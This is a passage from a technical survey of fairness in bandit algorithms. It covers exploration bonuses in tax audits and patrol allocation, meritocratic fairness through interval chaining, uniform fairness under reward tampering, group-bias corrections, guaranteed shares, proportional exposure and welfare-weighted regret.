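The rules predicted the correction to each return with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. The UCB rule added a bonus that grew with the disagreement between the trees. It selected more people with incomes above a million dollars than the greedy rule did, but even in its best setting it found $42.4 million in tax over the nine years, compared with $43.6 million for the greedy rule, a difference that could be chance. About 38.6% of UCB's audits changed the tax by less than $200, compared with 36.5% for the greedy rule.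 Over 5,400 audits, that is about 110 more people who were audited with little or no change to their tax.

Henderson and colleagues attribute the extra audits of high earners to prediction errors that vary in size. Corrections to large incomes differ widely even between similar returns, so the trees disagree about them partly because of randomness that more audits won't remove. The bonus therefore rewarded this aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty. It may also have been badly scaled. As they write the formula, the bonus is proportional to the variance of the trees' predictions, not their standard deviation. If the trees disagree ten times as much about one return as about another, the first return's bonus is a hundred times as large.

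In this case the extra scrutiny fell on the rich, which many people would welcome. With other data, the bonus could direct scrutiny at anyone with an unusual return, such as someone who has just started a business or has income from several countries. The agency might also be unable to check whether the scrutiny fell on one ethnic group more than others, because it may not have data on race.

### Patrols in little-known districts

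Ensign and colleagues show how badly a patrol rule can go wrong without a correction. In their model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to the number of incidents recorded there, and each incident the officer discovers adds to the record. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the initial records and luck.

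Simulations with data from Oakland, California, gave the same result. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues don't test an exploration bonus, but a calculation shows what one could do. Suppose police have patrolled one district 1,000 times and found crime on 110 visits, and have patrolled a second district 20 times and found crime twice. The observed rates are 11% and 10%, but the KL-UCB scores are about 15% and 49%, so the next patrol goes to the second district. If officers keep finding crime there on 10% of visits, the rule sends about 600 patrols in a row before it returns to the first district. At one patrol a day, residents would be patrolled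 daily for more than a year and a half because the police knew little about their district.

The bonus also doesn't make each area's share of patrols match its share of crime, which is what Ensign and colleagues want. If the true crime rates were 10% and 11%, the matching shares would be about 48% and 52%. A UCB rule that maximises discovered crime very slowly learns that the second area is slightly better for finding crime, and in the long run sends almost every patrol there. It would do better if the rates were equal, because UCB ends up choosing equal options about equally often. Exploration can correct a wrong estimate of crime, but this imbalance comes from the objective, which favours sending every patrol to the area where crime is even slightly easier to find.

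### Random selection and limits on exploration

An agency that uses epsilon-greedy can learn about people without treating its own ignorance as a reason to suspect them, because people with unusual returns are no more likely to be randomly audited than anyone else.

Henderson and colleagues included this rule in their simulation. They also proposed *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, which sorts returns into bins by predicted correction, gives bins with higher predictions a greater chance of selection, and draws returns at random within each bin. Because the agency knows every return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate misreporting across all taxpayers.

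| Rule | Tax found | Audits with almost no change | Average error in estimated misreporting | Spread of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| UCB | $42.4 million | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

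All the rules except the fully random one found similar amounts of tax, so UCB's bonus neither raised more revenue nor led to fewer pointless audits than limited random selection did. Random selection also gave the agency a less biased estimate of misreporting, which matters because US agencies are legally required to produce such estimates. Adaptive Bin Sampling is right on average, but its estimate varies so much that in a single year it could easily be further off than UCB's.

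The test favored the greedy rule by starting with two years of random data and using returns from a random sample that the agency had designed to cover all kinds of taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues warn that a greedy rule might explore too little in a larger population. That risk is a reason to keep some random audits, but not necessarily to add a bonus.

For policing, Ensign and colleagues correct the records instead of the patrols. If one area gets 90% of the patrols and the other gets 10%, the system discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. This cancels the advantage an area gets in the data just because officers visit it more often. In the simulations, the corrected model settled near the right shares. A police force can apply the correction to the data it feeds into commercial software without changing the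 software. But the correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop and search people more readily in one area, its record will still be too high.

An agency that does use a bonus can limit how much of the burden falls on any one group, as PF-UCB does for patients. In the patrol example, the police could send at most one patrol in ten to a district because of its bonus. The 600 exploratory visits would then be spread over about 6,000 patrols instead of 600. The police would still need to make as many visits, but the visits would be less intrusive, and residents' own reports would have time to supply some of the missing data.

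## The rule that a worse applicant may never be favoured over a better one

An exploration bonus can put someone ahead of a stronger rival, and limiting exploration only makes this rarer. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, asked what it would take to rule it out. They call an algorithm fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets this condition in every round and for every pair of options:

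one option has a higher chance of selection than another only if its true expected reward is higher.

This is *meritocratic fairness*. The decision-maker chooses δ, for example 0.05, and that 5% covers all the rounds together, so a single violation in ten thousand rounds counts as a failure. (The name has other uses. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) applies it to selection in proportion to merit, which is a different requirement.)

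Under this condition, two equally good applicants must have equal chances of being chosen. A better applicant's chance must be at least as high as a worse one's but doesn't have to be higher, so a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance always meets the condition. The condition also doesn't require equal results for groups. A group that repays less often can get fewer loans, as long as each member has at least as good a chance as any applicant who is no better a risk.

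A bank that knew every applicant's true repayment rate could follow the rule without reducing its repayments, by lending to the best applicant and breaking ties at random. Joseph and colleagues show that the rule reduces repayments substantially when the bank has to learn the rates.

### Why UCB and the greedy rule both break it

When the bank in the earlier example has only one loan to make, UCB gives it to B (0.68 ± 0.10) instead of A (0.74 ± 0.02). If A is in fact the better risk, UCB has given the worse applicant a 100% chance of the only loan.

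The greedy rule picks A and is right about seven times in eight, which is far too unreliable for a condition that must hold in every round.

Both rules also break the condition whenever two equally good options have different scores, because they then pick the higher-scoring one with certainty. UCB chooses two equal groups about equally often over time, but it favours one group in some rounds and the other group in others, and each of those rounds is a violation. The greedy rule may favour the same group forever. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) finds that decision-makers who follow the highest current estimate break the condition even if someone offers them the same payment for every option.

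Adding some randomness isn't enough to satisfy the rule either. Thompson sampling would give A about a 7 in 8 chance and B a 1 in 8 chance, which violates the rule if B is in fact as good as A.

### Drawing lots among overlapping intervals

As long as the data leave open which of two options is better, a fair rule has to give them equal chances. Joseph and colleagues build an algorithm, FairBandits, on this principle:

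1. It calculates an interval for each option, wide enough that all the intervals very probably contain the true values in all rounds.
2. It links any two options whose intervals overlap.
3. It finds the option with the highest upper bound and enters it in a lottery, together with every option linked to it directly or through others.
4. It drops the remaining options for good.
5. It picks one option from the lottery, with equal chances for all, and updates that option's interval.

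The second and third steps are *interval chaining*. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, joins A, B and C, and the bank has to make exactly one loan.

| Applicant | Interval | Chance under greedy rule | Chance under UCB | Chance under chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72–0.76 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| B | 0.58–0.78 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| C | 0.67–0.69 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| D | 0.40–0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

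B has the highest upper bound, and the intervals of A and C both overlap B's, so all three enter the lottery. D's interval ends at 0.55, below the lowest value in the chain, so D is excluded.

B might be better or worse than A, so A and B need equal chances. The same is true of B and C. A and C must therefore have equal chances too, even though C's interval lies entirely below A's and the bank can be confident that A is the better risk.

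The rule is fair if every interval contains the true value, because everyone in the lottery is then better than everyone outside it, and everyone in the lottery has the same chance of being chosen.

The lottery earns the bank nothing on average, because the bank expects to earn 0.40 from A and to lose 0.20 on B or C. If similar people keep applying and the estimates stay the same, UCB returns to A after about 47 more loans to people like B, at a total cost of about 28 compared with always lending to A. Chaining keeps drawing lots until the intervals of A and B separate, which takes about 1,200 loans. About 800 of these go to B or C, at a total cost of about 470.

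These figures use ordinary 95% intervals, which are too narrow for a guarantee about all rounds together. The intervals in FairBandits would be more than three times as wide here, and separating two groups would take more than ten times as much data.

### The price grows with the cube of the number of options

Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits after T rounds is at most of the order of

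√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)),

where k is the number of options. For UCB1, the comparable limit is of the order of √(kT ln T). To see where the k³ comes from, consider the worst option in the lottery. It may be linked to the best one only through all the others, so it can fall short of the best by about k interval widths. Each option gets only one in k of the choices, so after t rounds the widths are of the order of √(k/t), leaving out the logarithm. The loss per round can therefore be as high as k√(k/t), or √(k³/t), and it becomes small only when t is much larger than k³. UCB needs a number of rounds proportional to k.

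Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair rule can avoid this. Their hard case has k options, ordered by success rate, with rates between about one third and two thirds. Neighbouring options have either equal rates, which happens a quarter of the time, or rates at most 2/(3k) apart. Telling whether two neighbours are equal takes on the order of k² results from each. Until then, a fair rule has to give every option the same chance as its neighbours, and therefore the same chance as every other option. Collecting that many results from all k options takes on the order of k³ rounds. The rule loses a constant amount in each of those rounds because it picks the worst option as often as the best.

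UCB doesn't have this problem because it only has to determine that the lower rungs are worse than the top one, without ranking them against each other.

Suppose there are ten groups with success rates in even steps of 1/30, δ is 0.05, and the observed rates match the true ones. Under the published interval formula, all ten groups then stay in the lottery for roughly 550,000 rounds, with an average of 0.15 fewer successes per round than if the best group were always chosen. With twenty groups in steps of 1/60, the lottery lasts about five million rounds.

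### Models that know when they don't know

In many applications, the expected reward depends on an applicant's features. Joseph and colleagues let each group have its own formula linking features to expected reward, as Komiyama and Noda do in their hiring model. In each round, one person from each group applies, and the algorithm picks one of them.

How fast a fair rule can learn then depends on an older idea, *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") *learning*. A KWIK model receives cases one at a time and must either predict each outcome to within a small error ε or abstain. It is given the true outcome only when it abstains. Its *KWIK bound* is the largest number of times it may have to abstain. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a closely related problem with an infinite penalty for a wrong prediction and a finite one for abstaining.

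The bank can turn KWIK models into a fair rule. It keeps one model for each group. If any model abstains, the bank draws lots among all the applicants. If every model gives a prediction, the bank uses an interval extending ε on each side of each prediction and applies chaining as before. The lotteries among all the applicants end sooner when the models abstain less often.

The conversion also works in reverse, so one can use a fair rule to predict an applicant's quality. The rule chooses between the applicant and an invented rival whose quality is set at 0, then ε, then 2ε, and so on. Suppose it gives the applicant the better chance against a rival at 0.60 and the worse chance against one at 0.65. The applicant's true quality must then lie between these values, because a fair rule may favour only the better applicant. If the chances are equal at two or more levels, the rule doesn't yet locate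 the applicant's quality precisely enough, and the model abstains. But an equal draw between applicants of different quality adds to regret, so the model can't abstain often if the rule has low regret.

For linear formulas, a known KWIK model for d features abstains at most about d³/ε⁴ times, and the resulting fair rule has regret of the order of T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5) once T is large. This grows much faster than √T, but the average regret per round still shrinks to zero.

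For other formulas, fairness makes learning far slower. Suppose an applicant repays only if they have every feature on some unknown list, such as a college degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. A simple unfair rule can learn the lists with regret of at most the order of k²d. It starts by assuming that every feature is necessary and crosses one off when somebody without it repays. Until it has crossed off a feature, it refuses people who lack that feature but would have repaid, while accepting others who are no better. A fair rule is not allowed to do this, and in the worst case it needs of the order of 2^d rounds, or about a million with 20 features, before it does much better than a lottery.

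### Many applicants and several places

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumptions that an employer sees exactly one applicant per group and hires exactly one of them, which is rarely the case. Up to k people apply in each round, in any mixture of groups, and the algorithm is not given anyone's group. It applies the same weights to everyone and estimates them by regression, with confidence intervals wide enough to stay valid when past results influence later choices.

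To fill a fixed number of places, it sorts the chains by their highest upper bound and accepts whole chains as long as they fit. It draws lots only within the first chain that doesn't fit. With two loans to make, the bank in the example would choose two of A, B and C by lot. With three loans, it would lend to all of them, and with four it would also lend to D.

If the number of places is unlimited, no lottery is necessary. The rule accepts everyone whose upper bound is above the break-even point and everyone chained to them. In the example, it lends to C as well as to A and B, because C's interval overlaps B's. C can no longer complain that B was preferred, but the bank loses money on the loan to C and learns almost nothing from it.

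Regret for a single place is of the order of dk√T, ignoring logarithms. Each group can have its own weights if all the weights are treated as a single list of length dk, which raises the order to dk²√T. With five features and ten groups, and ignoring constants, this guarantee starts to be useful after about 250,000 rounds, compared with 125 million for the guarantee based on KWIK learning.

Joseph and colleagues also simulated how often UCB violates the condition. They count a person as *mistreated* if UCB refused that person in a round in which it accepted someone of lower expected quality. Ten people with two random features applied in each of 10,000 rounds, and UCB accepted everyone with a positive upper bound. It mistreated an average of nearly 400 people per run over 100 runs.

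That is about 0.4% of the 100,000 applicants. Most of these people were probably in C's position. UCB refuses people only if their upper bound is negative, so a fully informed employer would usually have refused them too. They could still object that someone worse got in. The figure would probably be higher if places were limited, because a stronger applicant could then lose a place to a less certain one, as A does to B.

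In a second simulation, the majority made up 80 to 95% of applicants. Each applicant had two features, only one of which affected quality. The two features were always equal for majority applicants but varied independently for minority applicants. Over the first 25 rounds, UCB mistreated majority members at a significantly higher rate, because the minority's less common combinations of features had wider confidence intervals. Joseph and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a harmless correction, because the group that has suffered discrimination may be the majority, for example in data on criminal sentencing.

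### Lotteries that never end

Chaining is a bigger problem in large pools, because someone is more likely to fill each gap between two intervals. Joseph and colleagues consider the case of infinitely many options. If the options form a circle, every option has neighbours so similar that no finite amount of data can separate them. A chain then links the best option to the worst one, on the opposite side, and a fair rule very probably has to draw lots among all the options for ever. If the options fill a square, the best one is normally a corner. A fair rule can eventually find it, but this takes longer the closer the two best corners are in value.

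Real applicant pools are finite, but the company in *Hiring as Exploration* had about 200 applicants per opening and 106 features. With a linear model and one place per opening, the regret guarantee of order dk√T would be no better than a permanent lottery's until about 450 million openings, ignoring constants. The guarantee is only an upper limit, and the rule might do much better in practice. Still, the company had few past hires and its data predicted weakly, so the intervals would be wide and nearly everyone would probably start in the same chain. Interviewing applicants by lot might not be much worse than what the company's recruiters did, but it would give up most of the estimated gain from using an algorithm.

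Some organisations use lotteries when they can't tell candidates apart. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists research funders that award some grants this way, beginning with New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which followed in 2019, calculates an interval for each proposal. It sets a funding line at the estimate for the last proposal it could afford if it funded them in ranked order. It then funds proposals whose intervals lie above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie below it, and draws lots among the rest.

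With one loan to give, the Swiss rule would put the line at A's estimate of 0.74, so A and B would enter the lottery and C would not. Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT, maximises the number of top candidates selected in the worst case that the intervals allow. Here it would also give A and B equal chances and C none. But B's true rate is about as likely to be below C's as above it, so both methods have about an even chance of violating meritocratic fairness.

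Chaining violates a principle that Goldberg and colleagues defend, that if one candidate's interval lies entirely above another's, the weaker candidate must never win unless the stronger one does too. When C wins the draw, A can complain that the bank knew A was the better risk. If the intervals are all the bank has to go on, no rule can satisfy both this principle and meritocratic fairness here, because meritocratic fairness requires A, B and C to have equal chances and the principle gives C no chance. Meritocratic fairness protects C from losing to B, who may be worse, by letting A lose to C, who is almost certainly worse than A.

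### Is measured reward the same as merit?

The condition's strictness is also its main attraction. An algorithm can have low regret and still repeatedly treat the same few people unfairly, because low regret limits only the total loss. Joseph and colleagues considered allowing a small share of unfair rounds, but saw no clear way to do so without permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small population.

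However, the condition compares only people who apply in the same round. If a bank decides on applicants one at a time, the condition places no limit on its decisions. The bank could lend to B on Monday and refuse C on Tuesday without violating it. A lender could therefore avoid the lottery by changing when it makes its decisions, although C would be no better off.

The condition also treats expected reward as merit. Joseph and colleagues state that they assume an accurate formula connects the features to true quality, and they don't promise to correct for biased data or past injustice. If prejudiced interviewers decide what counts as a success, the candidates they underrate have less "merit" by definition, and the rule may reject them once the confidence intervals separate. FairBandits never retries an option it has dropped, whereas UCB1 would occasionally do so, and its estimates could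 then reflect a change in the interviewers.

Even with an unbiased measure, the rule defines merit for a type of applicant rather than for each individual. It guarantees an excellent borrower with a thin credit file only the same chance as everyone else whose application looks the same.

The condition is more clearly useful where selection is a burden. In tax audits, it would forbid giving one return a higher chance of an audit than another just because the first is harder to predict. Chaining would give the two equal chances until the agency had evidence that one contained a larger error.

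Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked Americans to judge the fairness of different ways to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with known repayment rates. Their version of the rule required only that the better applicant get at least as much as the other, so it allowed giving everything to the better applicant, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates. When the rates were 55% and 50%, the 200 participants in the first study rated the equal and proportional divisions as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant. They preferred the proportional division to the equal one at every pair of rates.

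In a second study, 1,800 participants also saw each applicant's race. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, they rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but only when the better applicant was white. So they did not judge by repayment rates alone. The experiments can't show what people think of lotteries under uncertainty, because participants knew the rates and the money could be divided. But they support Joseph and colleagues' description of their condition as only a minimum requirement for fair treatment.

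### A lower price when the options stay the same

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that fairness can reduce performance much less in a more limited setting. The options are a fixed set of participants, such as the workers on a platform, and each round brings a new job whose features the platform sees. Each worker has their own weights on these features, so different workers suit different jobs. Zhang and Wang require *uniform fairness*, which means that the condition must hold in every round for every job that could arrive, including rare kinds that never do.

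Their algorithm assigns jobs at random for a short period proportional to ln T, then uses the results to rule out workers who are clearly unsuited to a job. It chains together the remaining workers whose estimates differ by less than a threshold, which shrinks in proportion to √(ln T / t), and chooses at random among those chained to the best.

Regret is then of the order of (ln T)², compared with ln T for the best rules without the condition. The extra logarithm comes from jobs for which two workers are nearly equal:

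1. In round t, the rule can't separate workers whose values differ by less than about √(ln T / t).
2. The chance that a job produces such a near tie is of the same order.
3. Drawing lots then loses at most an amount of that order, so the expected loss in the round is of the order of ln T / t.
4. Adding this up over T rounds gives (ln T)².

An ordinary rule follows its best estimate, which is typically off by about 1/√t. By the same reasoning, it loses about 1/t per round, or about ln T in total. For 10,000 jobs, ln T is about 9, so fairness multiplies the regret by roughly nine, ignoring constants. Zhang and Wang prove that no uniformly fair rule can achieve regret of a lower order.

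This doesn't contradict the k³ result, because Zhang and Wang hold the number of workers fixed and exclude the hardest cases. They assume that near ties are rare and that every worker is clearly the best choice for some share of the jobs, which keeps data coming in about everyone. The ladder described earlier doesn't meet the second assumption, because most of its options are never the best. The theorem also excludes a worker who is second best at everything, who may have particular reason to want protection from unequal treatment.

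Zhang and Wang also cover rewards that follow smooth curves instead of straight lines, where fairness adds at most logarithmic factors. With only two workers, an existing algorithm is fair, because finding that one isn't the best settles their order. With three or more, that finding doesn't show how the worker compares with each of the others, so dropping workers fairly takes more care.

In simulations with ten options, ten features and 5,000 rounds, the fair linear rule made far fewer unfair choices than the greedy rule or UCB, and its regret was on a similar scale. The results were similar in a test that used real data on 6,497 wines to decide which of three invented agents should sell each one. Neither test resembles hiring or lending, where most people apply once and each applicant has their own features. The earlier guarantees by Joseph and colleagues cover that case, but with much higher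 regret.

### When someone tampers with the results

Any rule that treats people unequally based on recorded results gives them a reason to manipulate the records. For example, a seller might post false complaints about a competitor. Zhang and Wang measure such tampering by C, the total size of all changes to the recorded rewards.

A small amount of tampering can cause lasting unfairness that does not show up in the regret. Suppose two sellers are equally good for many customers, and someone falsifies the early results so that one looks worse. The fair rule for smooth rewards then drops that seller for those customers and collects no more data that could correct the mistake. The rule treats the two sellers unequally in a constant share of all rounds, but the platform loses no revenue because the other seller is just as good, so a platform that monitors only revenue would not notice. The total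 tampering required grows only as a power of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. With similarly little tampering, an attacker can also make the rule permanently choose a worse option, and regret then grows in proportion to T.

The robust version of the linear rule extends the random period by a multiple of C and widens the chaining threshold by a multiple of C/t. These changes keep it fair, with regret of order (ln T)² + C, and again no fair rule can do better. In a simulated attack with a budget of 200 over 10,000 rounds, the ordinary fair rule did badly, as did the others, while the robust rule had much lower regret and made fewer unfair choices.

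The platform has to know C or an upper limit on it, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown C to later research. The guarantee is also useful only if C is small compared with the number of rounds. If customers rate every job by one group of workers a tenth of a point too low, the total distortion, C, grows in proportion to the number of jobs that group does. A platform that allowed for this would have to keep its threshold wide and go on drawing lots permanently, while one that didn't would eventually treat the lower ratings as proof of lower merit.

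## Other fairness requirements built into optimistic algorithms

If a platform suspects that its customers rate one group of workers too low, and it can estimate that bias, it can correct the scores instead of continuing to choose workers by lot. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a UCB rule that does this.

### Removing a bias from the results

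Their running example is a lender who judges each loan by its down payment, because the final repayment comes much later. If men make lower down payments than women but repay just as well, a rule that learns from down payments will favour women. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) points out that if the best option belongs to the underrated group and an option from the other group looks better, regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

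Schumann and colleagues fit a regression for each arm and one for each group. For an arm in the underrated group, the rule subtracts that group's predicted average from the arm's estimate and adds the other group's. It also enlarges the bonus to cover uncertainty about both averages. Suppose down payments, on some scale, average 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women, and men are the underrated group. A man has an estimate of 0.58, a woman has an estimate of 0.62, and each has a bonus of 0.05. LinUCB picks the woman, because her score is 0.67 and his is 0.63. The correction adds 0.10 to the man's score, plus perhaps 0.02 for uncertainty about each average, so his score rises to 0.77 and the rule picks him.

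The rule also makes a random choice in round t with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth decision. Its regret over T rounds, measured by the true rewards, grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. In simulations with ten arms, five of them in the underrated group, the rule chose from that group about 50% of the time once it had finished most of its exploration. Interval chaining and a variant of LinUCB both chose from the group less often when the bias was large.

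All of this assumes that the two groups have the same true average. Without that assumption, the lender couldn't tell a bias in down payments from a real difference in repayment. One test, which Schumann and colleagues offer only as an illustration, shows the risk. It uses household incomes in the Philippines, where households headed by women often earn more, and raises the scores of households headed by men. Schumann and colleagues think the gap probably exists because many Filipino women work abroad. If so, the difference in income is real, and the rule corrects it as if it were an error. A lender could avoid the assumption by estimating the bias from old loans whose final repayment it knows.

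### Guaranteeing a share of the selections

An employer can also leave the scores unchanged and reserve a minimum share of its choices for each group. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) requires that after any number of rounds t, each option has been selected at least r × t times, rounded down, where r is its guaranteed share. The employer may allow a fixed shortfall. Each share must be below 1/k, where k is the number of options.

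Before every choice, the algorithm checks whether any option has fallen too far behind its share. If so, it picks the one furthest behind. Otherwise, it follows UCB1 or any other bandit rule. Earlier work had guaranteed the shares only in the long run, which does little to help someone who applies in a year when the shares aren't met.

In the earlier hiring example, 60% of hires from group A succeed, compared with 50% from group B. If the firm guarantees B 10% of the places, the guarantee has little effect until about the 8,000th hire, because UCB1 at first selects B more often than that anyway.

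| Total hires | From B under UCB1 | From B with the guarantee | Successful hires lost to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 880 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 9,750 |

Ordinary regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of hires. Patil and colleagues instead compare the algorithm with the best policy that respects the same guarantees. By this measure, the loss eventually stays below a constant, because the reserved hires provide all the exploration that UCB1 needs. In this example, their limit on the loss is less than half a successful hire after about 91,000 hires.

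The guarantee does not depend on merit, so B would keep its 10% even if all its hires failed. Patil and colleagues defend such shares as entitlements and mention a US government lawsuit against Facebook over housing advertisements. An algorithm that earns more by showing an advertisement to men will show it to fewer women, and a minimum share would preserve women's access however rarely they clicked. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines a guaranteed share for each group with meritocratic fairness among the group's members.

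### Selecting in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to the way bandit rules create a single winner. For example, a website that promotes music albums soon shows only the one that draws the most clicks, even if others are almost as good. Meritocratic fairness allows this. Wang and colleagues instead require each option's chance of selection to be proportional to its merit. Merit is a function f of the option's true expected reward, and whoever runs the system has to choose f.

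The division of places depends heavily on how merit is defined. If merit is the success rate, A and B in the hiring example get 55% and 45% of the places, and the firm loses about 455 successful hires in every 10,000 compared with hiring only from A. If merit is the success rate raised to the tenth power, A and B get 86% and 14%, and the loss falls to about 139. The firm keeps hiring from B at these rates even when it knows that A is better.

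Their algorithm, FairX-UCB, applies optimism to all the options at once:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for each option.
2. For every combination of values within the intervals, it considers what reward the firm could expect if those values were true and it selected in proportion to merit.
3. It takes the combination with the highest expected reward and draws an option with the corresponding chances.

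Uncertainty can reduce a weak option's share of places under this rule. Suppose merit is the success rate, and the firm knows that A's rate is 80% but estimates B's at 20%, with a possible range of 10% to 30%. If B's rate were 30%, B would get 27% of the places and the firm would expect 66% of its hires to succeed. If it were 10%, B would get 11% and the firm would expect 72%. Because the algorithm is optimistic about the firm's results, it assumes 10% and gives B 11% of the places, rather than the 20% B would get from the estimate alone.

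The total deviation from the right chances is at most on the order of √(kT), ignoring logarithms, so the average deviation shrinks to zero as T grows. This bound holds only if merit never comes close to zero and f isn't too steep. Otherwise, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the chances, and Wang and colleagues prove that the total deviation can grow in proportion to T under any algorithm.

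### Giving more weight to people who fare badly

When each decision falls on a different person, such as a patient, a good average can hide the fact that the first patients fared badly. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) describes measures that replace the average with a mean that gives low values more weight. Let m₁ to m_T be the benefits that patients 1 to T can expect before anyone makes a random draw. The mean of order p is

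((m₁^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p),

and *p-mean regret* is the amount by which this falls short of the best treatment's expected benefit. Order 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and the shortfall is called *Nash regret*. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-served patient counts.

Suppose the best treatment has an expected benefit of 0.8, and 10 of 100 patients get one with an expected benefit of 0.1.

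| Order of the mean | Mean | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minus infinity | 0.10 | 0.70 |

These measures are based on expected rather than actual results. If a doctor tossed a coin to choose between the two treatments for each of the ten patients, all ten would have an expected benefit of 0.45, although about half would get the worse treatment.

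UCB1 can do very badly here because it first tries every option once. If it always starts with the same treatment and that treatment has no benefit, the first patient's expected benefit is zero, and so is the geometric mean, even if every later patient gets the best treatment. Choosing at random for a while before switching to a standard UCB rule avoids this problem and, according to *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026), gives nearly the lowest possible Nash regret.

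Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, establish how much the negative orders increase regret. With k treatments and T patients, the best possible regret for a mean of order −q scales as √(k/T) when q is at most 1, the same as for the average, and worsens to √(k^q/T) when q is greater than 1. The table compares this with the best earlier guarantee, which was for a rule that explores at random before using UCB. It assumes ten treatments and a million patients and ignores constants and logarithms.

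| q | Best possible regret per patient | Earlier guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

With ten treatments, getting regret as low as for the ordinary average takes ten times as many patients when q is 2 and a hundred times as many when q is 3.

The hard case in the proof has one treatment that works and k − 1 that do nothing. Until the results show which one works, a patient has only about a 1/k chance of getting it, and so 1/k of the best expected benefit. A mean of order −q raises each patient's expected benefit to the power −q before averaging, so this patient's term is k^q times as large as that of a patient certain to get the best treatment.

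Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-HARE, puts the treatments in random order and tries those near the top more often. This quickly finds an "anchor", a treatment whose *lower* confidence bound is above zero. The algorithm then pairs risky trials with use of the anchor to keep every patient's expected benefit from falling too low. The theory assumes that no treatment does harm on average, so it suits choosing among treatments that have already passed safety tests.

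### Treating later people no worse than earlier ones

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, protect the people who come later. Suppose a bank chooses loan sizes between 0 and 1. Under *fairness in hindsight*, an applicant's loan can be smaller than any earlier applicant's by at most an allowance that grows with the difference between the two people. Two identical applicants may get different amounts only if the later one gets more. Gupta and Kamble compare this to legal precedent. They also consider a stricter rule that also forbids treating later people better, but a bank might then have to repeat its first mistake forever, and regret grows in proportion to T.

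An exploration bonus tends to violate fairness in hindsight. The bank in the earlier example lends to B, but if the next few people like B default, it starts refusing applicants identical to B. Fairness in hindsight only allows the bank to change from refusing such applicants to lending to them.

Their algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration (CAFE), therefore starts low:

1. It gives every applicant the same small loan, ε.
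2. It continues until one of the possible models of repayment fits the data far better than all the others.
3. It then follows the best policy for that model that gives everyone at least ε and treats similar people similarly.

How much the bank loses under this requirement depends on how much it can learn from small loans, which people may repay even if they would default on large ones. If the information from a loan of size x shrinks in proportion to x^M, CAFE's regret over T applicants is at most of the order of T^(M/(M+1)) ln T. For 10,000 applicants and ignoring constants, that is about 9 when M is 0, 920 when M is 1, and 4,300 when M is 2. Gupta and Kamble construct cases in which no rule that is fair in hindsight can do much better. In one of them, a single full-sized loan would reveal everything the bank needs to know, so an unrestricted bank would lose at most 1. But if a bank bound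 by fairness in hindsight made that loan, it would have to give a full-sized loan to everyone who came afterwards.

Alternatively, x could be the chance of getting a standard loan. The information is then proportional to x, so M is 1, and with 10,000 expected applicants CAFE would start by giving everyone a 1% chance. This is much like random exploration, except that the bank could never lower anyone's chance below 1%, even after learning that they would probably default.

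### Bounding a gap that nobody can observe

Some requirements compare how two groups fare, and selective labels make such comparisons unreliable. *Equality of opportunity*, for example, requires lenders to accept the same share of each group's good borrowers. If a bank calculates this share only from people it accepted, it gets 100% for both groups, however many good borrowers it refused.

Predicting the missing outcomes can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 70% of another would repay. If the bank refuses 60% of the first group and overestimates the repayment rate of those it refused by 15 percentage points, it overstates the group's overall rate by 9 points. The 10-point gap then appears to be 1 point.

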